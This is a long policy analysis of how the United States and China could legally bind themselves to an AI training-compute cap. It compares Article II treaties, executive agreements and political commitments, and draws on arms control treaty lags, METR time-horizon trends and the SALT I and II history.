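# Executive agreements and ratified treaties as fast routes to international limits on AI

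## The legal forms an international AI limit could take

An international limit on advanced AI is a promise between governments about what they, and the companies under their jurisdiction, will not build. Some legal forms for such a promise bind a state in international law, and others carry only political weight. In the United States, a binding form may need approval from two-thirds of the senators present, a majority in each house of Congress, or only the president. The choice of form affects how soon a limit takes effect, whether it lasts after the government that made it leaves office, and how far a rival can rely on it.

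The United States and China could promise each other that neither will train an AI model with more than a stated amount of compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The same wording could appear in a treaty that goes to the Senate, an agreement that the president signs alone, or a joint statement issued after a summit.

### From agreed text to binding obligation

Diplomats negotiate a text and then settle its final wording by a formal act. The treaty glossary of South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, mentions voting on the text, initialling it and signing it. Some agreements bind states on signature alone, according to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a survey for the research service of the US Congress. Most modern treaties also require the parties to exchange or deposit instruments of ratification, the documents in which each government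 declares its consent.

When a treaty requires ratification, signing it confirms the wording and shows that the state is willing to continue the treaty-making process, but does not yet commit the state to the terms. Signing does create a weaker duty, which the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes as an obligation to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty might matter more than usual for a compute cap. A state that builds an extra missile between signature and ratification can later dismantle it in front of inspectors, but if it trains an extra model and then deletes it, the other side has little way of knowing that no copy remains. A training run above the cap during that interval would therefore arguably defeat the treaty's purpose, though a government that wanted the run would presumably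 argue the opposite.

Ratification is a state's formal act of consent towards the other parties. In the United States, the Senate consents to a treaty and the president then ratifies it or declines to, although Americans often say that the Senate ratifies treaties. Entry into force is the date from which an agreement binds its parties, and the text normally specifies how that date is set. States can also agree to apply a text provisionally before then. Mulligan gives the unusual example of a maritime boundary agreement with Cuba, which went to the Senate in 1978 and which the executive branch has kept applying ever since through a series of two-year executive agreements.

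### Two meanings of "treaty"

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on law of treaties* (2010), a later copy of the 1969 text, defines a treaty as any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A protocol or an exchange of notes can therefore be a treaty. In US law, the word usually means only an agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present have consented. American lawyers call this an Article II treaty, after the article of the Constitution that provides for it. Any other binding international agreement is an executive agreement.

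A Chinese negotiator would therefore be right to see a written executive agreement on compute as a treaty like any other, and a US senator would also be right to see it as a way around the treaty process. According to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Treaties and International Agreements*, all binding forms are equally capable of creating international obligations, and the choice among them is mainly a matter of domestic law and policy.

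The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) reports scholars' estimate that Article II treaties make up less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the Second World War era. Most of the others are based on statutes that Congress had already passed.

### Who has to agree in Washington

For the compute cap to become an Article II treaty, US negotiators would sign it, the president would send it to the Senate, and two-thirds of the senators present would have to vote for it. If all hundred vote, thirty-four can stop it. The House of Representatives has no vote. The Senate can also consent with conditions. Mulligan distinguishes reservations, which change what the United States owes, from understandings, which clarify how it reads a provision. The president must accept the conditions to ratify the treaty, and the other state must also accept any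 reservation or amendment to the text. Senators might want an exemption for military models, or a reading of "train" that excludes further training of an existing model. China would then have to decide whether this was still the deal it had signed. Presidents have withdrawn from some Article II treaties without a Senate vote, though their power to do so is disputed.

A congressional-executive agreement needs an ordinary statute, passed by majorities in both houses, instead of a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The difference is smaller in practice because the Senate usually needs sixty votes to end debate on a bill. Congress can act before or after the negotiation. In 2018 it authorised a class of data-sharing agreements in advance, and in 2020 it approved the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada after it was negotiated, which is less common. This form suits a compute cap because one bill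 could both approve the agreement and require American developers to obey it. Withdrawal is more complicated, since the authorising statute may set conditions on it, and a president who leaves the agreement does not repeal the law that Congress passed to carry it out.

A sole executive agreement needs no vote. The president concludes it under powers that the Constitution gives the office directly, as with the 1973 agreement that ended US participation in the Vietnam War. It binds the United States internationally as fully as an Article II treaty does, but Brookings explains that presidents may use it only for obligations they can meet under their own constitutional authority. A president could order federal laboratories to stay under the cap, but it is much less clear whether such an agreement could restrain a private company without a further statute. Courts are more likely to uphold a sole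 executive agreement if Congress approves or stays silent, Mulligan writes, and it is unclear what they would do if Congress objected and the president's authority was ambiguous. Because the president makes the agreement without Congress, a later president can end it the same way.

Some scholars would give presidents more room than this. They argue that a president needs no specific authorisation for an agreement if existing law already lets the executive carry it out, no statute has to change, and Congress has not expressly opposed it. The Obama administration defended an anti-counterfeiting agreement partly on such grounds. Critics reply that every binding agreement must rest on the Constitution, a ratified treaty or an act of Congress. The dispute matters for a compute cap because, under the looser theory, what the president can promise abroad would depend on the president's existing powers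 to regulate AI developers.

The remaining binding form is an executive agreement made under an existing Article II treaty. The Senate in effect consented when it approved the parent treaty, so the president needs no new vote as long as the new agreement stays within what that treaty authorised. In 1957 the Supreme Court gave effect to an agreement of this kind, on criminal jurisdiction over US forces in Japan. No obvious parent treaty exists for a compute cap, so this form looks useless for a first agreement. It might be quite useful for a second one, because AI thresholds go out of date quickly and a parent treaty could empower the two governments to revise them by executive agreement. The United States and Mexico have a similar arrangement for their shared rivers and border, in which a joint commission makes decisions that the US government can approve case by case without a new treaty.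 The parent treaty would govern how either side could end such a revision.

Finally, the two governments could make a political commitment, which official US documents call a non-binding instrument. No one outside the executive branch has to consent, the commitment creates no obligation under international law, and either side can drop it. The best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states made commitments on borders, human rights and military confidence-building. The executive branch claims the power to make these commitments without Congress. Parts of Congress have contested that claim since at least 1969, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

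| Form | Who must consent for the United States | Binding in international law? | Who can end it for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | President, plus two-thirds of senators present | Yes | In practice the president; Congress's role is in dispute |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President, plus majorities in both houses | Yes | Usually the president, subject to the statute |
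| Sole executive agreement | President | Yes | President |
| Executive agreement under a treaty | President, within the Senate's earlier consent | Yes | President, subject to the parent treaty |
| Political commitment | President or an executive agency | No | President, usually at once |

For the binding forms, the agreement's own withdrawal clause also governs how much notice the departing state owes.

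Courts have given almost no guidance on which agreements require which legal form. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court held that the question was political and declined to answer it. The choice is therefore left to custom and bargaining between the branches. The State Department considers eight factors, which point in different directions for a compute cap. The risk to the nation as a whole, past practice with arms control and the likely preference of senators all favour an Article II treaty. A need for prompt conclusion, or a short duration, favours an executive agreement. When the Senate approved treaties on conventional forces in Europe and on chemical weapons, it declared that it would consider militarily significant arms limits only as Article II treaties. A 1961 statute is slightly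 more permissive and also accepts an act of Congress. Neither the Senate's declarations nor the statute mentions compute, so a president who wanted to avoid the Senate could argue that they don't cover a compute cap.

### Executive agreements and political commitments

An executive agreement binds the United States, and breaking it violates international law. Breaking a political commitment is not in itself unlawful, though it may be damaging, embarrassing or dishonourable. People often treat the two as the same because a president can make either without a Senate vote.

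Two deals the United States made in 2025 show the difference between binding and non-binding commitments. In March, it exchanged diplomatic notes with El Salvador on transferring people to that country in return for funding and other support. In April, it signed an agreement with Ukraine that set up a reconstruction investment fund. The Senate voted on neither deal. The Ukraine deal is a binding agreement and the El Salvador deal is a non-binding instrument, according to *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

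Whether an international agreement is binding depends mainly on whether the parties intend a legal obligation, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), the State Department's rules on the subject. The form of the document does not settle this, and even an exchange of notes can bind. Vague language is evidence that the parties do not intend an obligation. For example, a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" is too loose to bind anyone. A numerical cap on compute would be far more specific, so if Washington and Beijing wanted it to be non-binding, it would be safest to say so in the text. Under the same rules, an agreement can be binding even if it provides no way for a third party to settle disputes, and a US-China agreement could easily lack such a provision.

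### What the executive branch must tell Congress

Congress has passed laws requiring the executive branch to report international commitments that presidents make without a vote. In 1969 a Senate inquiry began to uncover military assistance and base agreements that the executive branch had made without Congress's knowledge. Congress responded with the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which required the State Department to send it every executive agreement within 60 days of the agreement's entry into force. The act did not cover political commitments, which presidents made more and more often. In December 2022 Congress extended the reporting requirement to some political commitments, with effect from September 2023.

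Under the amended law, the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, the Secretary of State must report every month to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees. The report must include the text of each agreement and "qualifying non-binding instrument" that the government finalised in the previous month, with a detailed description of its legal authority. It must also list those that took effect that month and any new legislation or regulation needed to carry them out. Publication must follow within 120 days, with exceptions that include classified texts and military operations. Reporting agreements once they are finalised, rather than after they take effect, helps Congress. If the president signed a binding compute cap that was not yet in force, members would see the text while they could still legislate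 for or against it.

A non-binding instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee writes to the Secretary about it. The top Democrat on the Senate committee wrote such a letter about El Salvador in April 2025, and the State Department sent the notes the following month.

A US-China compute pledge would seem to meet the significance test easily, but it could still be left out of the monthly report in two ways. First, the statute excludes anything that rests on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Second, under the State Department's rules, the government mostly won't send Congress documents that record the general outcomes of meetings between senior officials if it publishes them within 30 days. A line about compute in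 a summit statement might fall under that rule. The pledge would then be public, but Congress would get no statement of the legal authority behind it unless a committee leader asked.

The legal authorities that the State Department has published run from October 2023 to July 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) reviews a selection of them. For executive agreements, the department has relied most on statutes and least on existing treaties. For several, including a security agreement with Ukraine and the agreement that established the Board of Peace, it has cited only the president's powers under Article II. For every non-binding instrument, it has cited Article II alone, with the same explanation that the president may "determine the form and manner in which the Executive engages in diplomacy". It used this explanation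 for a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI and for the memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in Islamabad in June 2026. A non-binding compute pledge would very likely get the same wording.

Compliance with the reporting rules has been mediocre. GAO found that the State Department reported 311 agreements and instruments between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 of them late. *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (Hollis, 2026) counts 88 of the 311 as non-binding. Hollis, who once worked in the department's treaty office, thinks its performance has worsened since. The publisher of the online magazine *Lawfare* has sued over missing and late texts, and in August 2026 a federal court let most of the case proceed. These failures matter little to a foreign government, because under the department's own rules an agreement remains valid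 even if the department fails to report it properly. A report also gives Congress no veto, and the Cato Institute (2026) observes that telling Congress about an agreement is not the same as getting its consent.

### Speed, durability and credibility

Speed here means the time from an agreed text to a limit in operation. It excludes negotiation, which may take years whatever the form. The end point is operation rather than entry into force because a political commitment never enters into force; governments simply start to act on it. Executive agreements can be quick too. The United States and Cameroon signed an agreement on sharing specimens on 16 December 2025, and it entered into force thirty days later, on 15 January 2026, according to the State Department's February 2026 statement of legal authorities for agreements newly in force. Existing statutes provided the authority. A compute cap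 would be far more contentious and should not be expected to move as quickly.

A durable limit survives changes in a country's leadership and interests. A new president may dislike a deal because a predecessor made it, while a president who signed the limit in good faith may come to regret it once a rival, or a domestic company, seems close to a valuable capability. Hollis notes that states can usually end non-binding instruments immediately, whereas binding agreements tend to impose procedures and notice periods. A notice period gives the other side time to react, but it does not remove a government's reasons for leaving.

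A promise is credible if the rival has reason to believe it before seeing much of a track record. Credibility comes partly from verification, the means by which each side checks on the other, which governments can attach to any of the five forms. It also comes from the approval process. If sixty-seven senators vote for a compute cap, Beijing learns that a good part of the president's opposition accepts it, since one party rarely holds that many seats. A sole executive agreement is fast because it skips the Senate, but a president's signature alone gives Beijing much less evidence of what the next administration will do.

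## How long arms control treaties take to enter into force

Arms control treaties are the best record of how quickly rival powers have turned an agreed text into a binding limit. The table lists twelve well-known treaties in order of the time between signature and entry into force. Seven are between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, and five are open to many states. For those five, the signature date is the day the first governments signed.

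| Treaty | What it limits | Parties | Signature | Entry into force | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests, except underground | Many | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 2.2 |
| ABM Treaty | Defences against ballistic missiles | Two | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | 4.3 |
| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Two | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 5.8 |
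| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | Two | 8 Apr 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | 10.0 |
| Moscow Treaty | Deployed long-range warheads | Two | 24 May 2002 | 1 June 2003 | 12.3 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Spread of nuclear weapons | Many | 1 July 1968 | 5 Mar 1970 | 20.1 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | Many | 10 Apr 1972 | 26 Mar 1975 | 35.5 |
| START I | Long-range nuclear weapons | Two, later five | 31 July 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | 40.2 |
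| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | Many | 13 Jan 1993 | 29 Apr 1997 | 51.5 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Two | 3 July 1974 | 11 Dec 1990 | 197.3 |
| START II | Long-range weapons, above all land-based missiles with several warheads | Two | 3 Jan 1993 | Never | – |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) | All nuclear explosions | Many | 24 Sept 1996 | Not yet | – |

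Ten of the twelve treaties entered into force, after a median lag of 16 months and a range of 66 days to 16 years and 5 months. That median understates the typical delay because it excludes START II and the CTBT, which have not entered into force. If those two are counted as slower than the other ten, the median for all twelve is 28 months. On the same basis, the median is 12 months for the bilateral treaties and about three years for the multilateral ones.

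These medians depend heavily on which treaties are included and how they are classified. The table excludes SALT II, a missile treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but never brought into force. Including it would raise the bilateral median from 12 months to 26. The Limited Test Ban Treaty counts as multilateral because any state could join, but it needed only three ratifications to take effect, so in this respect it was closer to a bilateral treaty.

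Negotiation adds to the lag between signature and entry into force, and its length varies just as much. The final talks on the Limited Test Ban Treaty took eleven days, after years of earlier attempts. Negotiations on the CTBT began in January 1994, according to the Nuclear Museum, and the treaty opened for signature in September 1996, two years and eight months later.

### Approval at home and entry-into-force clauses

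The US Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19, fifty days after it was signed. It took more than eight months to approve New START, which was most of the time between that treaty's signing and its entry into force. The other country's legislature can take longer. The Senate approved START II three years after it was signed, while the Russian parliament took seven years and attached conditions that the Senate never met.

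For a treaty with many parties, the entry-into-force clause often matters more than any single vote. It sets how many states must ratify before the treaty binds anyone, and whether particular states must be among them. The Biological Weapons Convention needed 22 ratifications, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications from any states, followed by a 180-day wait. It could therefore take effect without Russia, which held the largest declared stockpile and ratified some months later. The United States joined four days before the convention took effect.

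The CTBT takes the opposite approach. It enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its second annex have ratified it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The listed states had nuclear power or research reactors and were members of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty. Such a list protects each state from being bound while a rival is not, but it also gives every listed state a veto. In August 2026 nine of the 44 ratifications were still missing, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. Russia's is one of them because it revoked its ratification in 2023. The United States and China signed in 1996 but have never ratified.

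States that wanted the nuclear test ban have mostly kept to it through voluntary moratoria. The CTBTO, which is preparing to monitor compliance, reports that participants at a recent conference on bringing the treaty into force called the moratoria valuable but no substitute for a binding ban.

Any sensible entry-into-force clause for a compute cap between the United States and China would require both to ratify, so each would have a veto. Negotiators might also want every other country with large data centres to join before the cap applies, since training could otherwise move there. That worry is reasonable, but the CTBT shows how much delay such a condition can cause. It would probably be safer to let the cap start with two parties and let either withdraw if large-scale training moves elsewhere.

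### Two test bans and the problem of verification

American, Soviet and British negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled the Limited Test Ban on 25 July, according to EBSCO's *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Signed*. Their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, the Senate approved it on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October. Recent fear helped, as the talks came only months after the Cuban missile crisis (Kimball and Boese, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

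The treaty was also quick because it did not ban underground tests outright, which was the hardest issue to settle. It banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. According to the National Archives' summary, underground explosions remained legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. The United States and the Soviet Union had argued for years about inspections to tell a small underground test from an earthquake, and the narrower ban did not require them to agree on those inspections.

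The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped the yield of underground nuclear weapon tests at 150 kilotons, took sixteen years to enter into force. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in July 1974. *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the text, dates ratification to 8 December 1990 and entry into force to 11 December. Checking a yield limit requires measuring the size of an explosion, which is harder than detecting one. Estimates from distant seismographs depend on the rock around the explosion, and the United States did not think the original terms gave it enough information to verify compliance.

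From November 1987 to June 1990 the two governments negotiated replacement verification protocols. They also ran joint experiments in which each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The final terms included seismic monitoring, on-site inspection and a method that estimates yield from the shock wave in the surrounding rock. The Senate then approved the treaty 98 to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*, and the treaty took effect about six months after negotiations ended.

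The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the ratification to the success of the joint experiments. That seems right but incomplete, because the Cold War was ending in the same years, and a Senate that trusted Moscow more would presumably have asked for less proof. The record is not enough to separate the two explanations, but it shows that the two-thirds rule was not the main obstacle once Washington was satisfied with the verification terms.

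In 1976 each government separately announced that it would observe the Threshold Test Ban's 150-kiloton cap pending ratification, according to FAS. The cap was therefore in operation about two years after the treaty was signed, and for the next fourteen years it rested on these two political commitments. The commitments did not settle whether the other side was complying, the question that delayed the treaty.

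A compute cap looks more like the Threshold Test Ban Treaty than the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre and help estimate its power use, but they can't show whether its machines are training one very large model or serving customers. Because the cap is a number, inspectors would also have to measure how much computing a training run used. If negotiators sign before settling how to do this, the treaty may be signed quickly but take a long time to enter into force. They could instead follow the 1963 example and start by limiting what each side can already observe from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres, though such a limit would constrain AI development only loosely.

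### Events between signature and ratification

A long gap also exposes a treaty to events that have nothing to do with its terms. The Soviet Union signed START I in July 1991 and dissolved that December, leaving its long-range weapons in four countries. In 1992, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to join the treaty alongside Russia. Russia would not bring it into force until all three had joined the NPT as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine was the last to do so, in December 1994, and START I took effect the same day.

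The Moscow Treaty had a shorter delay of this kind. The Russian parliament put off its vote in March 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq, and approved the treaty in May. START II was also delayed, and it never entered into force. Russia had made it conditional on the ABM Treaty remaining in force, and when the United States withdrew from that treaty in June 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II.

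Delay can therefore lead to further delay, since each extra month allows time for another dispute to hold up the treaty. The United States and China have many disputes that could do this, most obviously those over Taiwan and chip exports.

### Treaty lags measured in AI progress

During all these delays the weapons changed slowly. A missile limit that made sense in 1991 still made sense in 1994. AI systems change much faster, and the usual measure of their pace is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published since 2025. METR gives models mostly software tasks and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

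METR's original chart showed AI's time horizon doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the doubling time is D months, a treaty lag of L months spans L/D doublings, and the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/D). The table applies this formula to the lags of New START and START I, using the four-month doubling time, a shorter one that news reports took from METR's latest update, and a longer one of about seven months, close to the average for 2019 to 2025.

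| Doubling time | During New START's lag (10 months) | During START I's lag (40 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2.8 doublings, or 7 times longer | 11.2 doublings, or 2,300 times longer |
| 4 months | 2.5 doublings, or 6 times longer | 10 doublings, or 1,000 times longer |
| 7 months | 1.4 doublings, or 3 times longer | 5.7 doublings, or 50 times longer |

Suppose AI agents can complete tasks that take a person one work week when the two governments sign a treaty, and that this task length doubles every four months. If the treaty took as long as New START to enter into force, agents could by then complete tasks of five or six weeks. If it took as long as START I, they could complete tasks of about twenty years. The second figure is not a reliable forecast, because it assumes that the trend continues for ten doublings and that measuring a twenty-year task is meaningful.

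The most recent measurements in the trend are already uncertain. In May 2026 METR cautioned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a METR researcher's review of her own forecasts, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

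METR published a new measurement on 20 November 2026, using longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of these tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information. The models did worse where success depends on judgment. METR also asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, though Newsroom America notes that newer models come closer than those of a year ago.

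For treaty lags, the doubling time of AI time horizons matters more than the exact horizon, and it also seems more robust. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But a doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

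A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examines what agents do inside AI companies, using a stricter standard of 80 percent success. By that standard, he puts the time horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are more than thirty times longer. He also argues that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations imply.

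OpenAI's own data only partly support Naam's argument. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's November update, reports that agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October therefore did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task agents could handle at a given low success rate more than doubled in seven months, even on messy work. Reliable performance may well be improving more slowly, as Naam says, but an agent that succeeds a third of the time can still be dangerous if it can try repeatedly.

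Forecasts vary even more than measurements. In January 2026 Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. METR's November figure of a work week, or roughly 40 hours, is near the top of her range. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) she writes that a naive extrapolation, in which AI keeps speeding up AI research, gives superintelligence within a year. Naam thinks the data from inside the companies contradict such forecasts. Even the ten months New START took to enter into force would be too slow if Cotra's extrapolation held, but a lag of a year or two might be tolerable if Naam is right.

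Cotra was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast (interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

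The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident in that assessment that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If so, developers are finding other ways to improve their models, and a cap on compute would not stop those. If negotiators set the cap to fit the models that exist at signing, it would permit more capable ones by the time it took effect. They could set it lower to allow for the wait, but they would have to guess how much lower, which is plausible ten months ahead and close to hopeless forty months ahead. Otherwise the treaty would need to let the two governments revise the cap by executive agreement.

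## SALT I and SALT II, 1972 to 1986

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, produced the first agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Between 1972 and 1986 the two governments used three legal routes. The Senate approved a treaty on missile defences, and both houses of Congress approved a five-year agreement on offensive missiles. The Senate never voted on SALT II, the treaty meant to replace that agreement, but both governments kept to most of its limits for about seven years. Because the rivals and the weapons stayed much the same throughout, SALT allows a closer comparison of legal forms than most arms control does.

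### The two agreements of May 1972

Nixon and Brezhnev signed both SALT I agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty let each country defend two areas, with up to 100 interceptor missiles in each, and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range offensive missiles and ran for five years.

In a letter to Nixon (State Department, 1972), Secretary of State William Rogers recommended that the ABM Treaty go to the Senate and that the Interim Agreement go to both houses for a joint resolution, which passes like an ordinary law. His reason was that the Interim Agreement was limited in scope and time and would apply only until the two sides negotiated a fuller treaty. Both agreements dealt with strategic weapons, so duration and scope seem to have mattered more than subject in choosing the legal form. The joint resolution also satisfied the 1961 statute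 on arms limits. A president who wanted to pass a compute cap by ordinary majorities could cite this precedent and present the cap as temporary, though that argument would weaken with each renewal.

The joint resolution saved no time. The Interim Agreement's own terms allowed it to enter into force only when the ABM Treaty did, and Congress did not finish the resolution until the last week of September. Both agreements took effect on 3 October.

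On 6 May the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov offered to observe both agreements from the day of signature, according to the negotiating statements in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021). The American delegation agreed in principle two weeks later. It took the offer to mean that neither side would do anything the agreements would later prohibit, unless either side gave notice that it no longer intended to ratify or approve them. The freeze therefore applied from the day of signing, four months before it became legally binding. This constrained the United States, which had begun building a missile-defence site in Montana that the ABM Treaty would not allow.

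The agreements could start this quickly because they mainly banned new construction. A compute cap would be similar, since each government could promise at the signing not to begin a training run above it. Projects already under way would be harder to settle. The Interim Agreement let both sides finish the land-based launchers they were building, which helped only the Soviet Union, because the United States was building none. A government with a company halfway through a large training run would have a strong reason to ask for the same exemption.

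### What the Interim Agreement froze

The agreement limited launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that hold missiles ready to fire. Neither side could start building a new fixed launcher for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. Each could add submarine launchers up to a ceiling if it dismantled an older launcher for every new one.

| Missile launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
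|---|---|---|
| Land-based, in use or under construction in May 1972 | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, baseline | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | About 2,358 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers, with replacements | 710 | 950 |

The freeze did not cover bombers or mobile land-based missiles, and it let both sides modernise the missiles inside their launchers. The United States went on installing Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles, which carried several warheads each, so it could add warheads without adding launchers. The agreement also restricted launchers for "heavy" missiles, but the delegations never agreed on what made a missile heavy. The United States gave its own definition in a unilateral statement, which did not bind the Soviet Union. Negotiators of a compute cap could easily have the same trouble defining a term like "training run".

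The commentary accompanying the text describes the freeze as "a holding action", meant to give negotiators time to agree on fuller limits. Its five-year term allowed time to attempt a treaty without requiring either side to accept the frozen numbers permanently. The American delegation added some pressure by stating that the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if there was no fuller agreement within five years. The United States did not act on this statement, and the ABM Treaty lasted until 2002.

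A five-year term would be far too long for a compute cap. If AI time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double fifteen times before the term ended.

### The Jackson amendment

The freeze left the Soviet Union with 38 percent more missile launchers than the United States. The Nixon administration told Congress that the American lead in multiple warheads, bombers, overseas bases and general technology made up for this. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, did not think that lead would last. According to an account in the Congressional Record (1972), he said, "You cannot freeze technology," and argued that technology could not substitute for numbers in a permanent treaty.

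Jackson proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. The administration showed no sign of accepting this reasoning while the Senate Foreign Relations Committee was considering the agreements. It changed its position after the committee sent them to the floor without reservations and Jackson dropped a harsher proposal that threatened to end the Interim Agreement over future Soviet conduct.

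The House had already passed the joint resolution by 330 votes to 7 on 18 August, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes (*92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*, 1972). The Senate adopted Jackson's amendment by 56 to 35 on 14 September (Voteview, *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*, 1972). The House accepted the Senate's text by 308 to 4 on 25 September (Voteview), and the resolution became Public Law 92-448 (1972) on 30 September.

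The amendment did not change the Interim Agreement, but it showed negotiators what the Senate would expect next time. When talks resumed that November, equal numbers were among the main American aims, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. In 1977 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance listed equal totals first among the things the new agreement would achieve, in testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978). He added that the Soviet Union would have to dismantle about 300 missiles and bombers, while American programmes could go ahead as planned. American negotiators might have sought equal numbers without Jackson's amendment, but the Interim Agreement they signed before it did not include them.

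A cap on the size of any single training run would apply equally to both countries and so avoid the simplest version of Jackson's complaint, but a freeze on existing data centres would not. If the United States still had more computing capacity when the freeze began, Chinese leaders would have more reason to make Jackson's argument, and American senators might respond that other advantages made up the difference.

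### After the agreement lapsed

The SALT II talks took longer than the five years allowed, running from November 1972 to June 1979 under three American presidents. Much of the delay came from cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber called Backfire, neither of which fit the agreed framework. Moscow did not want to count Backfire as a long-range weapon. In March 1977 the new Carter administration proposed much deeper cuts, as well as a simpler deal that would have left both weapons for later talks. The Soviet government rejected both proposals as inconsistent with what it had agreed with Ford.

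The Interim Agreement therefore expired in October 1977 with nothing to replace it. Vance and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, each promised that his government would keep observing it while the SALT II negotiations continued. *Memorandum From Robert Linhard and Sven Kraemer of the National Security Council*, a White House paper of May 1986, explained that they deliberately used different wording so that nobody could mistake the two statements for a binding agreement. A binding extension would probably have raised the question of another vote in Congress. The two statements avoided that and kept the freeze in place.

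The two governments also kept the body that handled disputes, the Standing Consultative Commission. The ABM Treaty had created it, and the Interim Agreement used it too. In the commission, American and Soviet officials raised compliance questions and worked out procedures for dismantling weapons. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, said in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that the two sides exchanged the notifications required by its procedures under both agreements when it met in August 1979. The Interim Agreement had lapsed almost two years before that meeting.

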